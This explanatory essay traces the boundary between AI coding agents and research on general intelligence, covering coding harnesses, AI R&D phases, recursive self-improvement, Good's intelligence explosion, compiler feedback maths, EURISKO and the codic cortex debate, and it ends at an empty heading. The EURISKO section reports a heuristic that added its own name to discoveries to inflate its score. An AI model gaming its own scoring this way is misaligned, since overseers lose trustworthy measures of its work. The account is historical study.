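# The boundary between AI coding tools and research on general intelligence

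## What writing code and building an AI system each involve

AI coding tools are programs that write, test and repair other programs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, and researchers dispute whether any existing system qualifies. For a long time coding tools were products for software developers and AGI was a distant research goal, so few people needed to define the boundary between them. The boundary is harder to draw now because the leading coding tools run on general-purpose language models, and several of the companies behind those models want to build AGI and use the tools to make their next models. Where it falls matters because progress could become self-reinforcing if an AI that can program is close to being able to design a better AI. That may not happen if programming is the easy part of designing one.

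### Coding agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. On its own, it can write code but cannot test it. A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it write, run and correct code over many steps. The software around the model, which supplies the tools, memory and instructions, is called a harness.

Suppose a developer reports that the export button on a website does nothing. The harness passes the report to the model, along with a list of the commands it may use. The model produces a command, perhaps to search the project's files for the word "export". The harness runs the search and adds the result to the text. The model uses the longer text to produce its next command, which might be to open a file, change a line or run the project's tests. If a test fails, the harness adds the error message to the text, so the model can use it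 in the next attempt. The loop stops when the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit on time or cost.

Agents of this kind are recent. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its staff copied short snippets from a chatbot into their text editors from 2023 to 2025. They then moved to agents that could write and edit whole files, and later to agents that run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents.

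### Narrow and general systems

A narrow system is competent at a single kind of task. AlphaGo plays the board game Go and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and each outperforms people at its task but does nothing else. At the general end of the range is AGI, which *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines as roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. The report adds that current models already surpass people in many respects but are not yet general enough. Other definitions and tests of AGI set different thresholds.

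A coding tool is easy to confuse with a narrow system because its job is narrow, even when its abilities are broad. The model inside a coding agent can usually also summarise a contract or explain a poem. A program that could only turn short specifications into short functions would be both a coding tool and a narrow system.

### How developers build a frontier model

People building a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) write a training program, along with the code that prepares the data and measures the result. They don't write the model itself line by line, because its abilities are stored in its parameters, billions of numbers that the training program adjusts.

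Genewein and colleagues describe how AI systems are currently built. In pretraining, a large neural network called a transformer predicts what comes next in an enormous body of human-made text, and its parameters are adjusted after each error to reduce similar errors. Several rounds of fine-tuning follow. Some train the model on examples of instructions and good responses. Others use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever earned a reward. Over the past year, these later rounds have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. The developers then freeze the parameters. When the model is in use, retrieved documents, tools and extra computation for reasoning improve its performance further.

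Errors in AI development can be harder to detect than errors in most software. Running a test reveals a broken export button immediately. But a change to the training recipe can have no bugs and still produce a worse model, and the only dependable way to find out is to train a model with it, which takes compute, meaning time on large numbers of specialised chips.

### Engineering and research

AI R&D is all the work of producing a better AI system, from choosing ideas to running the final training. Anthropic divides the work of building a frontier model broadly into engineering and research. Engineering is writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research is deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next.

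Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the entries for computer scientists in O*NET, the standard American catalogue of occupations and their tasks, were too vague to track the automation of AI research. Its own list divides the work more finely, into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses this list to sort the work of the company's agents. Building and running are mostly engineering, while deciding and analysing are mostly research. Design includes both research ideas and engineering specifications.

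Neither category is the same thing as typing code. Engineers also watch over training runs, and an experiment in AI research is itself a program that somebody has to write. Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, points out that many of a researcher's tasks come down to jobs of a few hours, such as cleaning data or launching experiments. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic and co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, so the two texts do not count as independent witnesses.)

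Anthropic also sorts tasks by how much the person assigning them leaves open. A new employee carries out a task that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. More experienced employees receive a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and work out the method themselves. The most senior staff choose the goal, such as what the team should build next quarter. Research tasks vary in the same way. A researcher may receive an experiment with every setting fixed, a question such as why a model scores poorly on some test, or the freedom to pick the question.

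In one of Anthropic's own cases, the goal was clear and Claude had to find the method. After a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting after another until it isolated an obscure debugging flag. According to the company, by mid-2026 Claude could find methods in engineering and execute well-specified experiments in research, but large gaps remained in its ability to choose goals in both. Many sources call the missing ability "research taste". A plainer name is "research judgement", the ability to choose which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and to read the results correctly.

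These levels help explain a figure that made headlines in September 2026, when Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D. The word comes from Epoch's scale, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, no human in the loop. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" refers to AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Somebody still writes the prompt, so a system can lead a piece of work in this sense without having chosen the goal. Identifying the problem belongs to AL5, which Anthropic said it had not reached in any of the work it measured.

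### One research idea, from hunch to decision

The following case and its numbers are invented, but its steps follow the sequence OpenAI describes. In that sequence, researchers design an improvement, write evaluations, build what they need to test it at scale, catch bugs, and merge the winning ideas into a core training run.

1. A researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics better if the training program saved most of the mathematical text for the end of pretraining instead of scattering it throughout. This is not coding. She is choosing a goal.
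2. She designs a small test: two small models, the same text and the same compute, with only the order changed. Both will answer 500 mathematics questions, and a general test will show whether anything else got worse. This is not coding either, although a precise design turns the next steps into specified tasks.
3. A coding agent alters the part of the training program that feeds in text, writes the scoring script and checks that both models will see the same material in total. This is coding.
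4. The agent launches both runs. One crashes because a disk is full, and the agent clears space and restarts it. This is engineering, most of it done through code and commands.
5. The results arrive. The new order scores 41% and the old one 39%, while the general test slips by half a point. The agent calculates that with 500 questions the standard error of such a difference is about three points, so luck alone could easily produce the gap. That calculation is coding. Deciding what to believe is not. The gain may be real, or it may be noise, or the late text may happen to resemble the test questions, in which case the model has not become better at mathematics at all.
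6. She decides whether to pay for a larger test. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of text, so a model ten times as large on ten times as much text costs about a hundred times as much, on chips that colleagues want for their own ideas. She could also repeat the small test with different random starting values, which is cheap, or drop the idea. This is not coding.
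7. If she goes ahead, the agent adapts the program to run across many more chips. This is coding again, of a harder kind.

The label "not coding" describes the kind of work a step involves, not whether a language model could do it. A model can certainly propose an idea or recommend a larger test, but how good its proposal or recommendation would be is an open question.

Nearly all of this project is coding, measured by lines typed. If the agent cut the coding from a week to an afternoon, the researcher would reach her ambiguous two-point result sooner. She might have ten such results by Friday, but no more chips than before to settle them. OpenAI reports a similar division of labour in September 2026, when people there still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its coding agents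 produced. That fraction is weaker evidence than it looks, because a decision fits in a sentence and a data pipeline takes hundreds of lines. Planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did a lot of it.

The example may also overstate the importance of ideas. Clark describes the field as mostly a loop in which people take a system that works, scale up some part of it, see what breaks, find the engineering fix and scale again. The coding steps matter more in that kind of work than in the example.

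### Recursive self-improvement

If the larger test succeeds, the new order goes into the next model, and that model makes a better coding agent, then AI has helped produce better AI. This process is called recursive self-improvement when the improved AI systems are in turn better at helping to produce their successors.

It need not involve a program that rewrites itself. In the example the agent's own parameters stay frozen from beginning to end. Its edits take effect in a successor, after a new training run that people approved. Genewein and colleagues say that they mean the "self" in a purely structural way, and they describe three routes by which such a loop can run:

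- Through code and designs, where AI systems produce better training programs, network designs or chips. This is where coding agents come in most directly.
- Through data, where the output of one generation becomes training material for the next. AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own games, while its underlying design stayed fixed.
- Through groups of agents, where specialisation frees resources that the group puts into further growth.

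Writers disagree about how much human help the term "recursive self-improvement" allows. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind include weak loops with people in them, and think that some are arguably running already. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes a system that improves itself with little or no human help. When OpenAI published its account of research acceleration, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noticed that it used the abbreviation "RSI" throughout without spelling it out, and guessed that this was the company's "new AGI". Because usage varies this much, the claim that recursive self-improvement has begun can be true under Genewein and colleagues' definition and false under Anthropic's, even if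 nobody disputes the facts.

### Three questions inside "just a coding tool"

Someone who calls a system "just a coding tool" may be making any of three claims. The first is that its makers want to sell software help and are not trying to build general intelligence. The second is that the system can program but can do little else. The third is that it can carry out the coding steps of an AI R&D project like the one above but not the steps that call for judgement. People switch between these claims, often within a sentence, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

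The answers can differ for one and the same system, as three cases show.

| System | What its makers aim at | How broad its abilities are | Which part of AI R&D it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's coding agents | AGI, and on the way there an automated AI researcher | Broad: a general language model in a harness | Well-defined research tasks of up to a few days, under human direction |
| Neural architecture search, which tries out many network designs and keeps the best | Better AI models | Narrow | One design choice, within limits that people set |
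| AlphaFold | Predicting protein structures, at a company that also pursues AGI | Narrow | None |

Everyday use is the only entry in the table that makes OpenAI's agents coding tools. A broad system like these can be used entirely for routine work such as repairing export buttons. Neural architecture search is as narrow as AlphaFold, yet Genewein and colleagues list it among the concrete examples of AI already contributing to the improvement of AI, so a system can take part in recursive self-improvement without being broad.

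## Programs that improve programs: optimizing compilers and EURISKO

The idea of recursive self-improvement is decades older than coding agents. The statistician I. J. Good gave it its classic form. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. With one unstated premise filled in (the third), his argument runs like this:

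1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better than people at designing machines.
3. If people managed to design that machine, a better designer could design a better one.
4. The better machine could do the same again, and so on.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" happen.

Good's argument is about design, not coding. He thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. He also considered machines faster and more accurate at routine calculation, and people more imaginative. A program that turned every specification into flawless code would not satisfy his premises, because someone would still have to produce the specifications.

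An earlier version, in Good's *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), requires only a machine "good enough" to be put to work designing a better one. A narrow system that designs well and does little else could meet that requirement.

Neither version specifies how large the improvements are. Each machine in the series could be better than the last, but with gains that shrink so fast that progress soon levels off, as the example of a compiler shows.

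### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write, into instructions that a processor can execute. An optimizing compiler also tries to make the resulting program run faster or use less memory. Programmers can write such a compiler in the language it translates, then run it on its own source code to produce a faster compiler. It seems that the faster compiler could then produce a still faster one.

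An optimizing compiler can't keep improving itself by repeatedly compiling its own source code. Suppose compiler A compiles its own source code and produces a faster version, B. An optimizer must not change what a program computes, so B gives the same output as A for any input. When B compiles the same source code, it therefore produces B again, and the improvement stops after one round. The same restriction applies to every other program the compiler processes, so an optimized chess program chooses the same moves as before, but faster.

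Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, found a loophole in this reasoning in 2008, during a public debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Suppose the compiler doesn't have time to search every possible optimization, so it stops at a deadline and applies whatever it has found. A faster version gets further before the deadline and finds more optimizations, so B's output is better than B.

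Yudkowsky assumed a first gain of 20% and, unrealistically, savings that rise in proportion to the amount of searching. The second version is then 24% faster than the original and the third 24.8%, and the series never gets past 25%. The gains don't compound to 44% after two rounds (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44) because each round starts again from the same source code. The faster compiler does 20% more searching and finds 20% more savings, which adds 20% of 20%, or 4%. The next round adds 20% of that 4%, or 0.8%.

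The limit is easy to derive. Write *k* for the feedback gain, the further improvement that one unit of improvement brings about. The final speed *s*, as a multiple of the original speed, is

*s* = 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

Multiplying everything by *k* gives

*ks* = *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *s* − *ks* = 1, so *s* = 1/(1 − *k*). With *k* = 0.2, that is 1/0.8, or 1.25. The subtraction is valid only if *k* is below 1, because otherwise the terms don't shrink and there is no finite sum.

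| *k* | Speed after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 9.95 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 51 | None |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 18.5 | 1,281 | None |

At *k* = 0.9 the compiler levels off at ten times its original speed. At *k* = 1 each round adds as much as the last, so speed grows steadily without exploding. The gains grow only when *k* is above 1. The early rounds are a poor guide to which case applies, because the speedup looks impressive either way. After three rounds, the compiler is 3.4 times as fast with *k* = 0.9 and 4.6 times as fast with *k* = 1.1.

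No real compiler would keep *k* constant. A compiler finds the easy savings first, and there is a limit to how fast a processor can carry out a fixed computation, so even if *k* started above 1, it would not stay there. One commenter on the debate described the speedups from profile-guided optimization, in which the compiler receives measurements from runs of the program, as worthwhile but modest.

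### Heuristics that work on heuristics

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built EURISKO, a program that could invent new ways of searching, which a compiler cannot do. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes six years of work that grew out of the failure of an earlier program, AM. AM explored elementary mathematics by making small changes to short pieces of code that each defined a mathematical concept. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalls that AM's amazingly simple methods seemed to bring superintelligent machines within reach, but that no automated super-mathematicians followed. Lenat attributed AM's failure to its inability to find new heuristics for the new fields it opened up.

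A heuristic is a rule of thumb, such as "if an operation has often been useful, try to generalize it". EURISKO stored its heuristics in the same format as all its other concepts, as entries with named slots for conditions, actions, past performance and so on. A heuristic could therefore operate on another heuristic as easily as on a number or a spaceship.

In an example Lenat gives, the rule about generalizing useful operations selected a heuristic called H12, which had a good record. H12's test for relevance joined several conditions with "and", and another heuristic made a variant that joined them with "or". The variant passed its relevance test much more often but was not actually relevant any more often. EURISKO deleted it and then generated several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One of them, never to replace "and" with "or" in the condition of a heuristic,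 became permanent.

EURISKO's most famous success was in the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, a war game in which players spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game and a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO varied the fleet, simulated battles of 2 to 30 minutes each, compared winners with losers, and turned the differences into design rules that guided the next variations. This took 1,300 hours of computing.

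The final fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 giant ships, each with one huge gun. In a typical first exchange of fire, EURISKO lost about 15 ships and the enemy about 5, which left 81 against 15. A few exchanges later the enemy had none. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules, and a quite different fleet won in 1982. Most of the general heuristics that EURISKO had found for the game still held, including one that favoured nearly extreme designs.

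Lenat acknowledged that most of what EURISKO found was loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit then left enough crew to run the ship. Lenat didn't claim that these findings would help a real navy.

Chip design is better evidence that the method could produce something useful outside a game. In *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons applied EURISKO to three-dimensional circuits, a field so new that it had no settled designs. The program assembled a device, worked out its behaviour and checked whether that behaviour was useful. A heuristic that favoured symmetry led to a simple device that computes two logical functions at once, which Lenat adopted as a building block. About one in 500 plausible candidates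 was interesting, and the search used roughly ten times as much computing as designing the fleets.

### How much of the work was Lenat's

Every morning, Lenat went through the Traveller heuristics EURISKO had produced overnight, removed those he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. He estimated that he deserved about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. The program generated candidates and ran experiments, and Lenat supplied research judgement by reading the results and deciding which lines were worth pursuing. The program did recognise the value of most of its discoveries without him, but he had chosen the domains and written the vocabulary in which it searched.

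EURISKO came closer to recursive self-improvement than any other program of its day, and it could invent rules for designing fleets and chips, but it was weakest at programming. Lenat had stored its control code as ordinary concepts so that EURISKO could rewrite it, but he reported that this "always resulted in bugs". He attributed the bugs to EURISKO's inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning. It had occasional successes with other parts of its own code, such as learning to replace one equality test with a faster one, but most such changes were useless or broke something. Lenat concluded that large programs are so finely balanced that a random change nearly always produces an error.

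EURISKO could also corrupt its own scoring. One new heuristic quickly reached almost the maximum score for worth. Lenat's team found that whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics had access to the whole program, including any safeguard the team might add, so Lenat finally made a small body of code that they could not modify. Builders of modern self-rewriting agents have to protect the agents' scores for the same reason.

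### Why EURISKO stalled

In 1983 Lenat thought the main obstacle was representation. Each of his early heuristics had one block of code for the condition and another for the action. These blocks were often more than a page long, and small random changes to them almost always produced rubbish. He split the code into dozens of specialised slots, which shrank the average piece from 60 lines to 3, and the same simple changes began to yield valuable heuristics. EURISKO could also define new slots itself.

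That was not enough. In one run on mathematics, 500 hours of computing produced 200 interesting concepts but only 11 valuable new heuristics, none of them a powerful one specific to the field. The program had begun that work with fifty heuristics for mathematics, so the return was thin. (It isn't a measurement of *k*, since one good heuristic may be worth more than fifty mediocre ones.)

Four years later, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, revised the diagnosis. They say that EURISKO's final limit was its lack of knowledge, rather than computing time, as they had expected, or the need for new representations, as they had hoped. People learn mostly at the edge of what they already know, so a program that starts with little knowledge learns slowly. They compare such a program to a campfire too small and isolated to set the nearby trees alight. Lenat (1989), in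 *When Will Machines Learn?*, adds that even the largest learning programs had only a tiny fraction of a six-year-old's knowledge.

Lenat's remedy was Cyc, a project to write down by hand the everyday knowledge that newspaper writers take for granted. It had about half a million entries by 1989. Lenat expected roughly a hundred times as many by the end of 1994, after which the system would learn mostly on its own and from texts. He jokingly named 1 September 1994 as the day when machines would learn, but Cyc had not begun to learn mostly on its own by that date.

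Yudkowsky, who regarded Cyc as a waste of Lenat's life, had a different explanation. He thought EURISKO lacked "insight", meaning the kind of abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Its changes to itself were either blind or followed simple rules, and neither method gets far in a very large search space. When one commenter complained that he had ignored Lenat's own theory, which the commenter found quite plausible, Yudkowsky replied with a list of his earlier essays. Another commenter summarized his position that nobody can build an intelligence by putting in pieces of knowledge one at a time, because the system needs whatever generates them.

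The two explanations overlap, since the insight in Yudkowsky's explanation is itself a kind of knowledge, but they differ over the remedy. Lenat thought a large enough stock of ordinary facts would start the process, while Yudkowsky thinks no stock of facts would. Cyc is evidence against Lenat's remedy, at least when the facts are written by hand, but much weaker evidence against his diagnosis. Language models have since picked up a great deal of everyday knowledge from text without starting from a hand-built base, so a self-improving program that includes one is a fairer test of whether EURISKO failed for lack of knowledge.

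### Is "insight" anything definite?

Several people in the debate objected that "insight" explained nothing. One wrote that all insights eventually run out, as EURISKO's did, and that neither people nor computers have a magic ingredient. Another asked what evidence there was that insight applies to creating intelligences.

Yudkowsky used "insight" as little more than a name for whatever EURISKO was missing. Lenat's results suggest a way to measure it by hit rate, the share of proposed changes that turn out to be good. In his simulation of biological evolution, random mutation made almost no progress, while mutation guided by heuristics made rapid progress. His new slots raised the hit rate for heuristics. If insight means a high hit rate in a large space, a program can have more or less of it. But insight then depends on both the program and the language in which it searches, and a person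 had designed most of EURISKO's language. Nothing in the results points to a threshold at which insight suddenly appears.

Tim Tyler, a commenter who had worked on refactoring tools (programs that reorganise code without changing what it does), argued that understanding code is a matter of degree. He said machines already understand a little about how to modify code, and that this understanding has grown over decades through thousands or even millions of tiny steps, with no sudden gains. The reply was that people had written every step, and that things would look different if machines wrote them faster than people had.

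Tyler was probably right that the steps are gradual, but the results need not be. In the formula for the compiler, raising *k* from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the limit from 10 to 100, and at 1 the limit disappears, so a smooth improvement in the tools could in principle bring an abrupt change in the outcome. Refactoring tools are weak evidence about whether *k* would ever get that high because, like compilers, they don't change what a program does. The reply to Tyler is also dated, since coding agents now write some of those steps themselves, though people still direct them.

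### Have tools always improved tools?

Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, had imagined a team that builds tools to improve its own tool-building. Hanson asked why Engelbart had not taken over the world. Yudkowsky answered that a computer might give a 10% advantage on some problems, but people still did most of the work, and a mouse does not design better mice. He concluded that *k* < 1. Hanson found the 10% figure absurd, and asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at creating better computer tools.

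Yudkowsky conceded that computers help far more than that with particular problems, but he said the part of the gain that goes back into making better tools is what counts. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates this with a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys one bond that pays him $500 a year. If he spends the $500, his income rises once and then stays the same. If he instead owns $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, his holding grows by $4,000 in the first year and $4,160 in the second, and each year's gain is 1.04 times the last. His 4% is smaller than the compiler's 20%, but his total gain passes the compiler's ceiling of 25% in the sixth year and continues to grow.

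This answers the point about office workers, because a large gain in productivity can go with a small *k*. Hanson's broader objection remains. He pointed out that many innovations in history opened up new things for people to improve, and that each of those helped with the rest. He asked why only changes to the architecture of a mind should be called "recursive", and added that actual changes in the rate of growth have been very rare.

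Hanson seems to be right on that point. If recursion means only that improvements help to produce further improvements, economies have had it for centuries, and it does not guarantee an explosion. But the record does not show that tools can keep improving without people. With *k* = 0.5, every improvement that people make to their tools is eventually worth twice as much, and progress continues as long as people keep adding improvements but levels off if they stop. A long history of tools improving tools is therefore consistent with a *k* well below 1, with human effort sustaining the progress.

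Yudkowsky proposed testing the strength of such a loop by suddenly changing the tools and seeing how the rate of progress changes. Tyler had argued that Moore's law (then a doubling about every 18 months) was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers ten years older or ten years newer would alter those 18 months by a month or so. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on hardware from 1998. Yudkowsky thought that a large cluster of old machines could do it, but allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a real bottleneck. He admitted that he didn't work at Intel and couldn't answer his own question, so the example describes a test but gives no result.

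He contrasted this with an imaginary Intel whose engineers are themselves software running on the company's chips. The first doubling of chip speed takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after it 4.5, and the total never exceeds 36 months. In the continuous version, the speed of computers in the ordinary world is *e*^*t*, where *t* is calendar time. The software engineers' computers instead have speed *e*^*y*, where *y* is the working time the engineers have experienced. That time passes at the speed of their computers, so d*y*/d*t* = *e*^*y*. The solution is *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), which becomes infinite at the finite time *C*. Yudkowsky said that this could not happen in the physical world and that the scenario was not realistic. If a problem took the engineers ten years of their own time to solve, their chips would not improve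 during those years.

Hanson still found the word "recursive" ambiguous. It could mean that growth accelerates, in which case it is an open question whether sped-up researchers count as recursive. Or it could mean a loop of factors that reinforce one another, but such a loop may not accelerate. He also called the model extremely stark because it omits elements that even the simplest standard growth models include. Later models of AI R&D are meant to restore some of these, beginning with the supply of researchers and computing power.

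## Whether programming is a separate skill or needs general intelligence

Programming may be a separate skill, which a machine can have or lack regardless of its other abilities. An AI could then become better than any person at writing software, including its own, while remaining poor at most other things. Alternatively, programming well may require a broad understanding of the world, so a machine that had mastered it would already be close to AGI. People argued over this long before language models could write useful code. An early program, EURISKO, could invent rules for designing fleets and chips, but its attempts to rewrite its own control code always produced bugs.

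### A visual cortex for code

In the mailing-list post *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) described a module that would let an AI perceive programs as people perceive scenes. The human visual cortex turns signals from the eyes into edges and shapes before any deliberate thought. A codic cortex would do the same for code, and Yudkowsky meant the analogy to be exact.

People have no such module. Someone reading a program that plays tic-tac-toe goes through it line by line, recalls what each line is supposed to do, and builds an argument that the program plays the game. Unless the program is very small, the reader loses track of the details and starts reasoning about what the code is meant to do instead of about the code itself.

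An AI with a codic cortex would take in as much of the code at once as its working memory allowed, and notice features at every level. Suppose a line fetches data from an address without checking that the address is valid, a common cause of crashes. The missing check would be a feature of the code, as an edge is a feature of an image, and so would a guarantee elsewhere in the program that the address is always valid. Yudkowsky suggested that one way to build such perception was to run each line on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, and use the results to form a statistical picture of what the line does.

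He wrote, "A codic cortex doesn't write code. It sees code." The rest of the mind would decide what a program should do and design it.

### Why a compiler or Deep Blue does not qualify

Compilers already analyse code, and decompilers reconstruct source code from machine instructions. Yudkowsky thought they shared some functions with a codic cortex, a sensory module for code, much as a computer-aided design program shares some with a visual cortex. But a sensory module belongs to a larger system that forms concepts from what the module perceives and eventually comes to understand itself. Compilers and decompilers aren't part of such a system. Neither is a spreadsheet, so it isn't a "budgetary cortex" however well it represents budgets.

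Yudkowsky also considered Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue evaluated individual positions but, as far as he knew, never looked for patterns that recurred across the enormous tree of positions it searched. Kasparov had no mental module specialized for chess, but he had an ordinary visual cortex and powerful concepts for what he saw on the board. He could therefore reason about regularities, while Deep Blue relied on brute force.

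Yudkowsky also argued that Deep Blue was not a sensory module, because a sensory module is helpless by itself and Deep Blue was not. He admitted that this doesn't follow by definition, but he thought it was true in practice, because a system can't form flexible concepts of its own if programmers have written its higher layers directly. His standard is hard to use as a test because it rules out any program that does useful work alone, so no stand-alone coding tool could have counted even as partial progress.

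*Sensory modality for code*, a later forum post, compares a module for code to a camera system for robot soccer, which turns an image into the positions and orientations of the robots and discards details such as their texture. The module should likewise keep what the code does and discard how it does it, but the author couldn't work out how it would label what a piece of code does. That is a problem for the whole idea of a separate module, because the purpose of code often depends on things outside the code. A line that multiplies a number by 1.2 may be adding a sales tax or a safety margin, and nothing in the line shows which.

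### Why programming might come early

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, argued that an AI with a module that gave it a sense for code might program better than people while it still had only "relatively primitive general intelligence". Human ancestors never had to program, so evolution gave people no such sense. He compared a human programmer to a painter who has no visual cortex and puts down one pixel at a time, and he blamed the lack of a sense for code for the fragility of programs.

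Yudkowsky also expected an AI to benefit from its speed and from never getting bored. Optimizing compilers had already replaced most hand-tuning of machine-level code. A skilled person might still beat a compiler on one short passage, but the compiler could do far more optimization work across the whole program. He thought a sufficiently advanced AI might do the same at higher levels of design.

Beating people at programming would not be enough for an AI to redesign itself. He distinguished four stages in a machine's understanding of code:

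1. It can transform code without changing the algorithm, as an optimizing compiler does.
2. It can change algorithms in line with simple beliefs about what they are for. It would know, for example, what two versions of the same data structure have in common when one stores its items in a chain and the other in a block.
3. It can connect simple measures of usefulness to particular algorithms, so it can invent and test new ones, though they need not be good.
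4. It has a concept of intelligence as the product of its whole system and can connect that concept to its own source code. It could then invent a process that contributes to intelligence in a new way and fit it into the system.

In 2002 he thought the second stage was already beyond existing AI, at least if the AI had to work things out for itself. He expected any system without substantial general intelligence to stay at the first stage permanently, which makes general intelligence a prerequisite for serious self-improvement. He allowed that in theory it might not be a prerequisite, since evolution produced intelligence without being intelligent itself.

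Yudkowsky claimed that a modest general intelligence with the right module could be a superhuman programmer, so superhuman programming could come before more advanced general intelligence. He never claimed that programming could do without general intelligence.

### The "AI-complete" reply

The main reply, *Singularity and the codic cortex*, appeared without a byline or date on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit organisation concerned with nanotechnology and other future technologies. It probably dates from late 2009, since the institute lists it between posts from November 2009 and an obituary of the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who died on 7 December that year. Its author is very probably the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall. In a neighbouring post the writer mentions *Beyond AI* as his own book, which the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. J. Storrs "Josh" Hall* credits to Hall,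 and Hall's *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as president of the institute in 2009 and 2010.

Hall opens with a joke about a programmer who wrote thousands of working lines a day until he learned about loops. A loop is an instruction to repeat other instructions, so the programmer had been typing the repetitions himself. Hall uses the joke to dispute the claim that immunity to boredom is an advantage. He argues that a mind bored with repetitive work builds a machine to do it, and that any intelligent architecture will almost certainly be able to get bored.

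He mainly claimed that programming is "AI-complete", meaning that a machine could do it properly only if it had general intelligence. He accepted that much low-level programming is bookkeeping, which computers do faster than people. But in his view, the hard part is inventing new concepts and representations and understanding whatever the program has to simulate or analyse, and he saw no reason why an advantage in bookkeeping should extend to that. He therefore thought it improbable that a specialised organ would be much better at programming than the whole mind was at everything else.

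Hall also denied that people are especially bad at programming. He had punched his first 10,000 lines of code into paper cards, and by 2009 he could write in a few lines what had once filled a box of cards. People had improved by learning new ideas and building better languages, without rearranging their neurons, and he had seen no argument that rearranging them would be more effective.

His last argument was that an AI of average human ability would know nothing about how an AI works, because the average person knows nothing about it. To improve its own code significantly, it would have to outdo "a whole sector of the world's smartest humans", each a career specialist in one of the thousands of techniques that go into an AI. Being able to write another instant-messaging program would not help it do that.

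### What happened to automatic programming

Hall's historical evidence was automatic programming, a field of AI that flourished until the early 1980s. Its researchers wanted a system that could work from the same specification a human developer would get, written in technical English with equations and diagrams. The system would discuss unclear points with the customer and then produce the program. The field disappeared as a separate area during the 1980s, when AI as a whole went from boom to bust.

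Hall's post quotes someone whose mentor at Rutgers University had written his doctoral thesis on Psi, the last such project at Stanford. (Hall studied and worked at Rutgers, so the quote may be his own.) The mentor blamed the failure on the part of the system that had to understand English, which researchers couldn't build without solving the general problem of AI. Other parts of the work survived. For instance, languages with type inference use a theorem prover to help construct programs, as the old systems did.

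This account is one participant's view, reported secondhand, of a field that collapsed along with most of AI. Money and hardware could have been part of the explanation. The obstacle it identifies was finding out what the customer wanted, so it is evidence about one particular part of programming. A system could have been excellent at turning exact specifications into code and still have failed at that. Yudkowsky could have accepted the whole account, because he too thought a codic cortex was useless without a mind around it.

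Language models have since supplied the missing part, which was the ability to understand loosely worded requests. A coding agent can now start work directly from a complaint that an export button does nothing. The same models can also summarise a contract, which fits the mentor's diagnosis, as does the fact that nobody solved programming before building models that could understand English.

Hall also wrongly assumed that people would have to write any AI that could program, and so would first have to discover how programming works. Developers of language models instead wrote a training program, and the models learned to code through training. The developers didn't add a codic cortex either. A transformer processes code as text, with the same network it uses for everything else. Something like a module for code may form there during training, but nobody has to design it.

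### Do benchmark scores contain a coding factor?

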